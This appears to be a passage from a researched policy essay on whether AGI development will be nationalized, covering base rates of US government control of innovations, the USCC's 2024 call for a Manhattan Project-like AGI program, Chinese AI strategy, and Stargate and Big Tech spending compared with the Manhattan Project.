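The essays differ on whether the developers would merge and how quickly the government would act. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization* argued that Cheng and Katzke treated AI too much like a normal technology, and that if the government became extremely worried about superintelligence, it would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. Cheng and Katzke replied that officials might take three to five years to become that worried, and would try smaller measures in the meantime.

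If that reply is right, soft nationalization could lead to something like the Project. Which forecast is more accurate would depend largely on whether AI improves faster than officials change their minds. Three to five years from 2024 is 2027 to 2029, which overlaps with Aschenbrenner's dates.

Soft nationalization is also harder to test, because almost any increase in government involvement would fit. Another commenter objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight shouldn't count as soft nationalization, and Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term was a poor fit for many individual measures. The most informative part of their forecast is that it rules out a sudden merger of the leading developers under government control.

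### How often the government has controlled big innovations

A researcher on the Pivotal Research Fellowship tried to find out how often the US government had controlled important innovations. The researcher used a list that Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled, covering roughly 1880 to 2023. The list includes general-purpose technologies, ambitious technologies that a scientific field had tried to develop, and important technologies with both civilian and military uses. Examples include the computer and the first synthetic virus.

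The study counted the government as in control if, just before the innovation was first completed, it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Joint projects counted if the government had at least half of the power. Ordinary regulation did not count as control. The totals include fractions because some innovations had several developers under different arrangements.

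| Innovations | Under US government control | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars or Cold War | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 2.33 | 12 | 19% |
| High cost | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Lower cost | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

An innovation counted as high-cost if its cost, as a share of GDP, would equal more than $1 billion today. The researcher found no clear decline in government control over time, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The US share of research spending among seven large economies fell from about 52 percent in 1961 to 39 percent in 2020.

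The researcher then adjusted the overall rate for AGI in two separate ways. The first adjustment assumed a cold war with China for ten years, followed by a period in which 70 percent of years were peaceful. Forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, suggested giving the first ten years a weight of 56 percent. The calculation is:

0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35%) ≈ 30%

If the next ten years are peaceful, and 80 percent of the years after that, the same method gives 20 percent.

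The second adjustment reflected the high cost of AI by counting each high-cost innovation three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 ≈ 31%

The choice of three was a guess. Both results assume that somebody does build AGI, and neither says anything about when.

The researcher called all of these estimates exploratory, and they are very uncertain. If the 27.5 cases were a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 28 percent would run from about 15 to 47 percent. The differences between groups depend on one or two cases. If the government had controlled two of the eight high-cost innovations instead of three, the rate would have been 25 percent, almost the same as for cheaper ones. Changing one case in each direction would remove the gap between war and peace.

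These numbers are still a useful check on the word "inevitable". Going from a probability of 30 percent to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1. The specific arguments about AGI would have to be very strong evidence to justify that increase. They might be, since few of the innovations on the list could plausibly have threatened the government itself.

### What counts as control

A commenter objected that the study had coded government control badly. The study gave the airplane a zero because the Wright brothers didn't work for the government, even though aircraft makers built huge numbers of planes for it during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also got a zero, though the commenter pointed out that the US government had started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project.

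Under a looser definition, the government controls an innovation if it directs most of the work either before completion or during the first large-scale use in war. If we accept the commenter's account, both cases then change from zero to one, and the rate rises from 7.7 out of 27.5 (28 percent) to 9.7 out of 27.5 (35 percent). The new rate is a minimum, because other cases might change too. If we instead count only innovations that the government's own staff completed without contractors, the rate falls to 6.04 out of 27.5, or 22 percent.

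That stricter count is itself doubtful. The researcher classified people on the Manhattan Project as primarily government workers, despite their other affiliations, but classified the university team that built the early computer ENIAC under a military contract as academics. The distinction is hard to make for people like DuPont's engineers at Hanford, who worked for a private company on a government project.

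The researcher replied that the labels came mostly from Anderson-Samways, who had judged the airplane at the moment of its invention. The commenter answered that by this standard AI could never count as government-controlled, because a few academics had invented neural networks decades ago. The researcher accepted that it was unclear which stage would be crucial for AGI. If AGI develops as the airplane did, a private company will build it first and the government will then take control of its military uses. The study would record that outcome as zero, and Aschenbrenner would regard it as a disaster.

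The commenter also found the list arbitrary. Its entries ranged from "nanotechnology" to a specific method for changing which hosts a virus can infect. It included the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity or quantum mechanics. The researcher acknowledged that it also left out the gene-editing method CRISPR.

The study also didn't record how often the government had taken over work that private companies were already leading, only who was in control when an innovation was completed. This omission may be the more important problem for AGI, since Aschenbrenner predicted such a takeover. The Manhattan Project wasn't one, because no company had been trying to sell atomic bombs.

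### Would one project be better than several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, disputes the claims that Western AGI projects will inevitably merge and that they should. Forethought thought a single project would probably do more harm than good, but was very unsure.

It accepted that a merger would end the race between western companies, but argued that regulation could slow that race too and that competitors have a reason to expose one another's unsafe systems. The effect on China was harder to predict. Pooling all western chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to be careful, or it might persuade China to pool its own. A single project could have better security but would also be a more attractive target.

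Forethought worried most that a single project would concentrate power. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose abuses, and the project would be closer to the president. Its leaders could sell access widely and accept outside checks, but they could also stop once they were powerful enough.

Aschenbrenner also feared a coup, but by a company's chief executive, who he thought could carry one out without employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He trusted the checks that have restrained the US government so far, including officers who would refuse an illegal order. But a president whose AI systems had replaced officers and officials could also act without their cooperation, so those checks may be weakest in the situation where Aschenbrenner wanted to rely on them.

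The best argument for a single project is that fewer projects mean fewer chances of an accident. One reader of Forethought's note compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains some disasters. If each project had an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, one project would carry a 5 percent risk and five would carry about 23 percent. The difference would be smaller if all five used similar methods and so tended to fail together. A single project could also be less careful than the companies it replaced, so having fewer projects might not reduce the risk.

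Barnett and Scher rated a US national project as low-risk for misuse by outsiders, but high-risk for war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule. They also discussed *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe countries holding back dangerous AI progress by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher thought this would be stable only if each side could monitor and disrupt the other's work. A heavily protected project like the one Aschenbrenner wanted would make both harder and give a rival more reason to attack before the project was finished.

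### Other designs

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) preferred to leave AGI with private companies, under government rules, and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He hoped foreign investors would have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned. The United States would promise not to nationalize the company, which could keep some data centers abroad to make seizure harder.

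Bostrom argued that global share ownership would be fairer than a US government project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. That difference is fairly small, and owning shares isn't the same as having control. His example includes shares with 1,000 votes each that only some investors could buy.

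In his model, a single project needn't be a government project either. In one version, the United States helps a single private company by restricting its competitors and waiving antitrust law. That would remove competition much as a merger under the state would, so many of Forethought's worries about power would still apply.

Belfield wanted the United States and its allies to form a public-private partnership, partly modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which he acknowledged is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He compared the partnership with a national project and private projects, and ranked it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding harmful races and resistance to misuse. He ranked a national project first on security. Private projects came first only on feasibility, where he ranked the partnership last. The rankings are his own judgments, which he offered as a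 contribution to an unsettled debate. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project between countries, but its author describes the work as unfinished.

Hastings-Woodhouse asked how a government project could notice that it was in trouble. She suggested an emergency channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, based on a system that US intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wanted the project to develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping to limits on AI, so that its leaders could negotiate an agreement if building AGI proved too dangerous.

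## The 2024 commission's call for a Manhattan Project-like program

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his forecast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*.

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affected national security. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken says that Congress also wanted it to monitor the executive branch. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its 12 members, who usually hold six hearings a year, write a report and make recommendations. The commission can't fund programs or give agencies orders, and Congress can ignore its recommendations.

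All 12 commissioners voted for the 2024 report, so the idea had some support in both parties. But the commission's job is to look for dangers from China, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes its stance as generally hardline. The unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of what Congress would do than the same vote by 12 randomly chosen members would be.

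### What the commission asked for

The two-sentence recommendation is followed by two specific requests. The first is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and accompanying funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

A US agency normally can't commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, and Congress appropriates most funding one year at a time. This is a problem for a company deciding whether to build a data center for the government, because the building will take years to pay for itself. With multiyear authority, the agency can sign a longer contract, and the company can borrow against it.

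Second, the commission asked Congress to have the defense secretary give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem. This is the highest US priority rating for defense contracts under the Defense Production Act. Suppose a company makes electrical transformers and has an ordinary order from a hospital, an order from a shipyard with the lower "DO" rating, and a DX order from an AI data center. If it can't deliver everything on time, it must fill the data center's order first, then the shipyard's, then the hospital's. The data center's builder must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

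In 2007 the defense secretary gave a DX rating to a program for mine-resistant vehicles, which troops in Iraq needed urgently. The "artificial intelligence ecosystem" is far broader than that program and could include chips, servers, cooling systems and power equipment. A priority rating works by making other customers wait, so it helps less when more orders have it. If five developers had DX-rated contracts for the same chips, their orders would all go ahead of the universities', but the rating wouldn't determine which of the five was supplied first.

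The rating would also do little for the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all of them, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on AI. The US government could use the rating to make Nvidia serve a particular customer first, but the rating has no authority over factories in Taiwan.

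### Who would be in charge

The recommendation is clear on only two of the four questions that help to classify a project. The stated goal is AGI, and the government would pay, though perhaps not for everything. The commission didn't say who would own the chips, data centers or model weights, or who would make the main decisions.

The commission left the details of the program to the executive branch. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other commissioners, said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry.

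He was right about that, but the recommendation allows contracts that leave either side in charge. The government might specify the model it wants, keep the weights and decide who may use them. That would be a contractor-run state program and a government AGI project. Or the government might pay years in advance for computing power and access to whatever models the companies choose to build, which would be a private project with state support.

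The commission asked for public money and priority for private companies, which is much less than Aschenbrenner had predicted. It did not ask for secrecy, or for Congress to take over AI developers by buying one, merging several, or putting officials on their boards.

It also gives no cost. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would have cost about $115 billion a year in 2024, while matching its total cost, adjusted for inflation, would have taken only about $30 billion overall. Anyone who voted for a "Manhattan Project-like" program could have had either figure in mind.

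The commission also did not name an agency to run the program or a date for finishing it, and its definition of AGI would make it hard to know when the program had succeeded. The definition first describes systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI system that equals a good human mathematician would meet the first standard in mathematics but fail the second. The recommendation also switches between "acquiring" AGI and "U.S. AGI leadership", though a country can be in the lead without having AGI.

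The recommendation doesn't mention safety. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government. He accepted that there were risks and said "we're gonna have to confront those issues". His preference for American control doesn't address the possibility that neither government would control AGI, which is what Axios had asked about.

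### Where the idea came from

Others besides Aschenbrenner compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2024. In July, Donald Trump's allies were drafting an executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, according to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The draft also called for a review of "burdensome" AI regulations and for industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

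The draft order, as the newspaper described it, was about weapons and other military technology and didn't mention AGI. It also had no official standing. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on it, but the institute said the draft was not its official position. Trump's campaign said that only announcements from Trump or his authorized staff counted as policy.

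There is no good evidence that the commission's recommendation was a later version of this draft. Kuiken, a former adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, says he put the idea forward himself. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company that stood to gain from more military spending on AI. By the autumn of 2024, the comparison to the Manhattan Project was common enough that the commissioners could have picked it up almost anywhere.

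### The argument for a program

The commission never set out its reasoning step by step. Judging by the chapter on AI and what the commissioners said afterwards, the argument is roughly this:

1. AGI is within reach.
2. The first country to get it will gain a large advantage over the others.
3. China is racing to be first.
4. American companies might lose the race without public money and priority.

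The commission did not estimate when AGI might arrive or how much money would help. Kuiken told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed". That may fairly describe the leading companies, but it isn't a reason to think they are close to AGI.

The chapter does argue for the second point in general terms, opening with the claim that a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power, particularly where there are first-mover advantages. It is less clear whether AGI has such advantages, and some of the chapter's own evidence suggests that followers can catch up cheaply. It cites a New York Times report that Chinese companies were building almost entirely on American open models, whose weights anyone can download. If that continued, some of the benefit of an American program could go to China unless the program kept its models closed and protected them from theft,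 neither of which is in the recommendation.

The fourth point is hard to reconcile with the chapter's comparison of the two countries:

| Area | The commission's comparison in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese makers about five years behind in mass-producing leading logic chips |
| Cloud computing | Three US companies with 67 percent of the world market; the three largest Chinese companies with about 8 percent |
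| AI models | Chinese companies at least a year behind, or two years according to Alibaba's chairman |
| Top 2 percent of AI researchers | 57 percent working in the US and 12 percent in China in 2022 |
| AI research papers | China ahead in number; US ahead in citations |

OpenAI, Google and Meta were building with tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, according to two analysts quoted in the chapter, and most Chinese companies could not get nearly that many. The United States had built this lead with private money. Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced two months after the commission's report, was also to be privately funded.

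The commission could reply that the US lead was shrinking. In 2019, 65 percent of top researchers worked in the United States and less than 3 percent in China. A shrinking lead is a good reason to do something, but it doesn't show that the companies were short of money or that a race for AGI was the right response. A shortage of power equipment would be a better reason for government priority, and a DX rating could help with that without a Manhattan Project.

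### Was China racing for AGI?

The third point matters most, because "racing" implies a rival. When the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked for the evidence in the report that same day and found very little. AGI appears only a handful of times in the nearly 800-page report, always in the recommendations. The pages comparing Chinese and American AI cover chips, cloud computing, models, data and military uses, but contain no claim that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI. Lovely asked why the commission would leave out solid evidence if it had any, though he did not claim that China wasn't racing.

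He also found mistakes that suggested nobody with technical knowledge had checked the draft. The chapter refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". One reader replied that people can get these details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That seems correct, and the errors aren't evidence about China. But they do suggest that the commission paid too little attention to the technical side of its top recommendation.

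The chapter describes extensive Chinese state involvement in AI. The largest project it covers in detail is Eastern Data Western Computing, a plan to build data centers in western provinces, where land and energy are cheap. By June 2024 the government had invested about $6.2 billion in it, and companies and other investors had added more than $28.4 billion. State-owned telecom companies are the main operators. The plan also includes a national network that would pool the data centers' computing power and allocate it where it is needed.

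The Chinese state largely runs this project and supplies some of the money. But the goal is to provide computing power for the whole economy and to help poorer regions develop, so it isn't a government AGI project. The $150 billion or more that China had put into its chip industry since 2014 wasn't one either. Both would be useful to a state that later decided to build AGI, and the computing network in particular could save it a lot of time.

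Other parts of the chapter seem inconsistent with a crash program. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and Baidu's chief executive complained that so many models wasted scarce computing power. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have concentrated its chips in fewer places. Regulators also required companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that the answers were politically safe. A government institute was building a model that drew its answers from a fixed collection of official documents and was meant to teach Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

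Lovely pointed to China's national AI plan of 2017, which set a target of 1 trillion renminbi for the AI industry in 2030. That is about $138 billion at the commission's exchange rate, or roughly a sixth of one forecast for the world market that year. It looks like a target for an ordinary industry. But the plan was seven years old by 2024, as the same reader objected, and nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since. A government that decided to race in 2024 would also have had good reasons not to announce it.

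### The commissioners' defence

In February 2025, Axios asked whether recent progress by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made the commissioners feel more urgency. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than they had thought. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

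Helberg made a claim about what China was doing, while Kuiken argued that the United States should act even if it didn't know, because the consequences of being wrong were so serious. He did not say that the commission had secret evidence, although it had received classified briefings and could put sensitive material in a classified annex.

DeepSeek supports Kuiken's argument better than Helberg's. Its models surprised many Americans, which shows that outsiders can underestimate Chinese AI. But DeepSeek is a private company created by a hedge fund, and its success is no more evidence of a Chinese state project than OpenAI's success is of an American one.

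The weakness of Kuiken's argument is that it would justify a race against almost any rival in almost any technology with high enough stakes. It also leaves out the effect on China. Some people who followed Chinese AI thought China had not been racing for AGI but might start if the United States did. If each government assumes the worst about the other, both will race, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Levin and Maas described.

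USCC could have dealt with the uncertainty more cheaply by requesting a classified assessment of Chinese work on AGI, but none of its ten main recommendations includes such a request. In the last of the ten, it requested a similar assessment of how well US intelligence could detect Chinese preparations for war, such as stockpiling oil or moving factories to military production.

### What has come out since

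Some public evidence suggests that Chinese leaders care about something like AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. In August 2025 the government published its "AI Plus" plan, whose main targets are for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

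*Two Loops*, a USCC staff paper from March 2026, describes a similar strategy. It argues that open models let Chinese companies use AI widely without the best chips. Factories that use a model produce data that competitors can't find on the internet, and developers can use that data to improve their models for other factories. The paper warns that China could build an advantage this way even if US controls limited its computing power for training.

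Qazinform's *How China's data strategy could reshape the AI race* summarizes an August 2026 brief in which the commission makes a related point about China's state-backed data markets. The brief also mentions problems that the leaders of a centrally directed project would want to solve quickly, including poor data quality and private companies' reluctance to take part.

The commission's annual report for 2026 came out on November 18, according to Jiji Press' *中国、対日圧力を多角化*. It found that the Chinese military was trying to get Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese companies had used such chips remotely through data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere. It concluded that China still had much less computing power than the United States, mainly because of export controls (UA.News' *US Commission* (2026)). If AGI requires the largest training runs, having less computing power would make it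 hard for China to win a race to build it, though China might still enter one.

The commission describes a Chinese government that pays for infrastructure, promotes the use of AI and buys it for the army, while companies build most of the leading models. None of this is evidence of a government AGI project. The commission is a useful source on this question because it has a strong incentive to publicize such a project if it finds one. A secret program remains possible, and some of what the commission knows is classified.

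### What Congress did with it

The commissioners were still taking the report to members of Congress and the administration when they spoke to Axios. Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill, though Axios expected work on specific legislation to increase.

To follow the recommendation, Congress would normally have to pass one law to create the program and another to fund it. As of late 2026, it is not publicly known to have done either. It did address AGI on a smaller scale in the defense authorization act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study future AI systems, including AGI, and propose policy for them. The Genesis Mission, a federal program to use AI in scientific research, came from an executive order in November 2025 rather than an act of Congress.

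The commission seems to have stopped calling for an AGI program, at least in public. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), published a year after the AGI recommendation, gave first priority to a new agency that would combine the offices handling export controls and sanctions. ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* listed the ten main recommendations, and an AGI program was not among them. One of the ten, on advanced technology including AI, was in a classified annex, so the commission may have repeated its request there, or it may have seen no point in asking again.

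Kuiken's public emphasis has also changed. In March 2026, as the commission's vice chair, he told Reuters that the United States and China differed greatly in how much they were using "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. He said the gap was compounding over time, according to Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*. A Manhattan Project for AGI would not obviously close the gap he described, which is in how many machines are working in factories and warehouses.

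## Stargate and private spending on the scale of a state project

On January 21, 2025, two months after the commission asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. Stargate was a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Trump called it "the largest AI infrastructure project in history", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025). The companies planned to raise the money themselves, although the announcement made Stargate look like the start of a state program.

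### What the companies announced

According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The announcement mentions national security, jobs, and re-industrialization, but the data centers are for OpenAI, not the government.

SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the initial equity funders. Neowin reported that SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Masayoshi Son as chairman. MGX is an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, so the initial funding was linked to a state, though not to the United States.

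Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote the next day that the partners didn't have the money. They didn't have $500 billion in hand, but Musk underestimated how much SoftBank could raise. By October 2026, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). That money went into OpenAI as a whole, so we can't count all of it as spending on data centers.

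### What they have built

"Stargate" has become a name for many separate contracts. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe builds the data centers, Oracle runs them, and OpenAI uses the computers. Oracle also owns the chips at a site under construction in New Mexico, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers.

Abilene is the most advanced site. Two of its eight buildings opened in September 2025, and the full site will use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The campus was nearly complete by November 2026, and OpenAI had already trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra there, according to UA.News' *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*. Oracle had all the permits for the next big campus, in Shackelford County, Texas. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate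 AI US data center* lists further sites in Wisconsin, Ohio and Milam County, Texas.

Some plans have shrunk or moved. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped plans to expand Abilene to about 2 gigawatts. Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect", but OpenAI's head of infrastructure confirmed that the company had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. A separate agreement between the two companies for 4.5 gigawatts remained in place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

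Oracle and OpenAI dropped the planned expansion of the Texas site for commercial reasons. ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе* cites difficult financing talks, OpenAI's changing demand forecasts and its wish to use newer chips. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to keep a competitor's chips out of the vacant space and tried to bring in Meta as the tenant. None of these accounts mentions the government influencing the decision.

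OpenAI also cut its total planned spending on computing from $1.4 trillion by 2033 to about $600 billion by 2030. If the first plan covered eight years and the second five, the yearly average fell much less sharply than the total, from $175 billion to about $120 billion.

In August 2026, OpenAI also leased a 10-gigawatt data center campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus, in southern Ohio, will cost more than $500 billion, and its first phase should open by 2028, according to *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (The Straits Times, 2026).

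At $50 billion per gigawatt, 1.2 gigawatts at Abilene would be worth roughly $60 billion, or 12 percent of the $500 billion, after almost half of the four years. The true share is higher because the partners have also spent money on unfinished sites, but they would still have to build a great deal in the next two years to reach $500 billion on time.

### What the government contributed

Crusoe had started building at Abilene in 2024, before Trump's election, so the government didn't start the project. The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* (2025) describes Stargate as a venture the companies had formed and the president "talked up". His support probably made it easier to attract investors, though nobody can say by how much.

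The government has also helped in more practical ways:

- **Energy.** Trump declared a national energy emergency the day before the announcement. At the White House he promised to use emergency powers to help the companies build their own power plants.
- **Permits.** In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers and to make federal land available for them.
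- **Taxes.** A law passed that month lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it, instead of over several years.
- **Land.** The Ohio campus is at a former federal uranium enrichment plant. The government also chose gas power plants there as a project for Japan to finance under the two countries' trade deal.

Most of these measures help anyone who builds a large data center. The Ohio project received more direct help, but its power plants rely on Japanese money. Congress is not publicly known to have appropriated any money for Stargate. The federal government was not among its equity funders and didn't choose what OpenAI would train or who could use the results. Stargate is therefore a private project with state support, even though OpenAI's goal is AGI.

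### The benchmark in numbers

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that private actors could not fund a project costing 0.4 percent of GDP a year, as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. US GDP reached an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026 (Richter 2026, *Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth*), so 0.4 percent would be $132 billion a year.

Stargate's $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, or 0.38 percent of GDP at the 2026 rate and 0.41 percent of the 2025 total of $30.8 trillion in the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. The announced sum almost exactly matches the benchmark, probably by coincidence.

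The largest technology companies are spending far more. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips) for 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined plans at $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion in October. These plans equal about 2.2 percent of GDP, or five and a half times the benchmark.

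| Spending | Per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak, scaled to 2026 | $132 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak during Apollo, scaled to 2026 | $264 billion | 0.8% |
| Stargate, as announced | $125 billion | 0.38% |
| Four companies' planned capital expenditure, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

The NASA figure is twice the one Levin and Maas used for Apollo because it covers the whole agency, not only the moon program. Stargate falls well short of the NASA figure, but the four companies together spend almost three times that figure.

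### Does the comparison hold up?

The difference between announced and spent money matters a lot for Stargate. It matters much less for the four companies, which by Fitzgerald's count had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish article on their accounts, gives $496.7 billion, perhaps because it leaves out some leased equipment. Either total is about 2 percent of GDP over those nine months.

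A better objection is that most of this spending isn't for AGI research. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of the computing power serves people who use existing AI models or rent ordinary cloud services. The companies don't publish enough detail for outsiders to separate out AGI research. But the four companies together would match the Manhattan Project's peak if $132 billion, or 18 percent of the $730 billion midpoint of their planned range, supported the development of new models.

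The distinction between doing research and serving customers is also less clear for AI than it was for the bomb. A uranium plant has few other uses, but a company can often switch chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model. Levin and Maas imagined a final stage that might only require reassigning existing cloud capacity.

Counting buildings and machines is also a fair way to measure the Manhattan Project, since most of its money went into plants and the production of uranium and plutonium.

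The four companies also build data centers abroad, and they invested heavily before the AI boom, so not all of their spending can be attributed to the boom in the United States. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings was 2.5 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is worth about $400 billion a year, three times the benchmark. Some of it may have nothing to do with AI, but it excludes foreign data centers and what businesses would normally have spent.

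The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion in total, or roughly 1 percent of US GDP in 1945. The same share today would be about $330 billion. If the partners do spend $500 billion, Stargate will be about one and a half times as large as the entire Manhattan Project relative to GDP, even though its yearly spending is slightly below the project's peak.

Even after these corrections, private companies can clearly pay for work on this scale. But the money is spread over several competitors and many products, so it is much less certain that any one company is making an effort like the Manhattan Project.

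However, a single developer may soon reach the benchmark. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If it does, that would be about 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the benchmark.

A sprint, as Levin and Maas defined it, would need at least ten times the resources of existing projects. Ten times Stargate's planned budget would be $1.25 trillion a year, or 3.8 percent of GDP, and ten times the four companies' capital expenditure would be about 22 percent of GDP. No government is likely to spend that much outside a world war, so a state project could no longer dwarf private efforts as they imagined.

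### How large a national project could be

A government might still achieve more by putting the computing power in one place. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large such a project could be if it had plenty of money and political support. They weren't predicting or recommending one.

They took NASA's peak share of GDP, which came to $244 billion in 2025, and supposed that the project spent this much every year for three years. If 80 percent went on hardware, and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power every year, the project could buy as much computing power as $779 billion would have bought in the first year:

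0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion

A dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Berg and Ho assumed a training run of 100 days, with the chips working at 40 percent of their maximum speed. They doubled the result, because chips run faster when they do less precise arithmetic, and got about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Their second method started from the growth of Nvidia's sales. The project would take over most of the AI hardware in the United States, equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Using both methods, Berg and Ho concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was possible by the end of 2027. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 500 times as much as the largest run at the time they wrote. It would come roughly two years ahead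 of the existing trend.

Electricity seemed unlikely to stop the project. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, and US companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas power in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders for power equipment.

This project is so large because it combines chips that companies would otherwise divide between them, not because it adds money. Berg and Ho expected US companies to spend an average of $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, almost as much as the $244 billion they assumed for the government. Putting the existing chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and advance progress by about a year, even if the government did little else.

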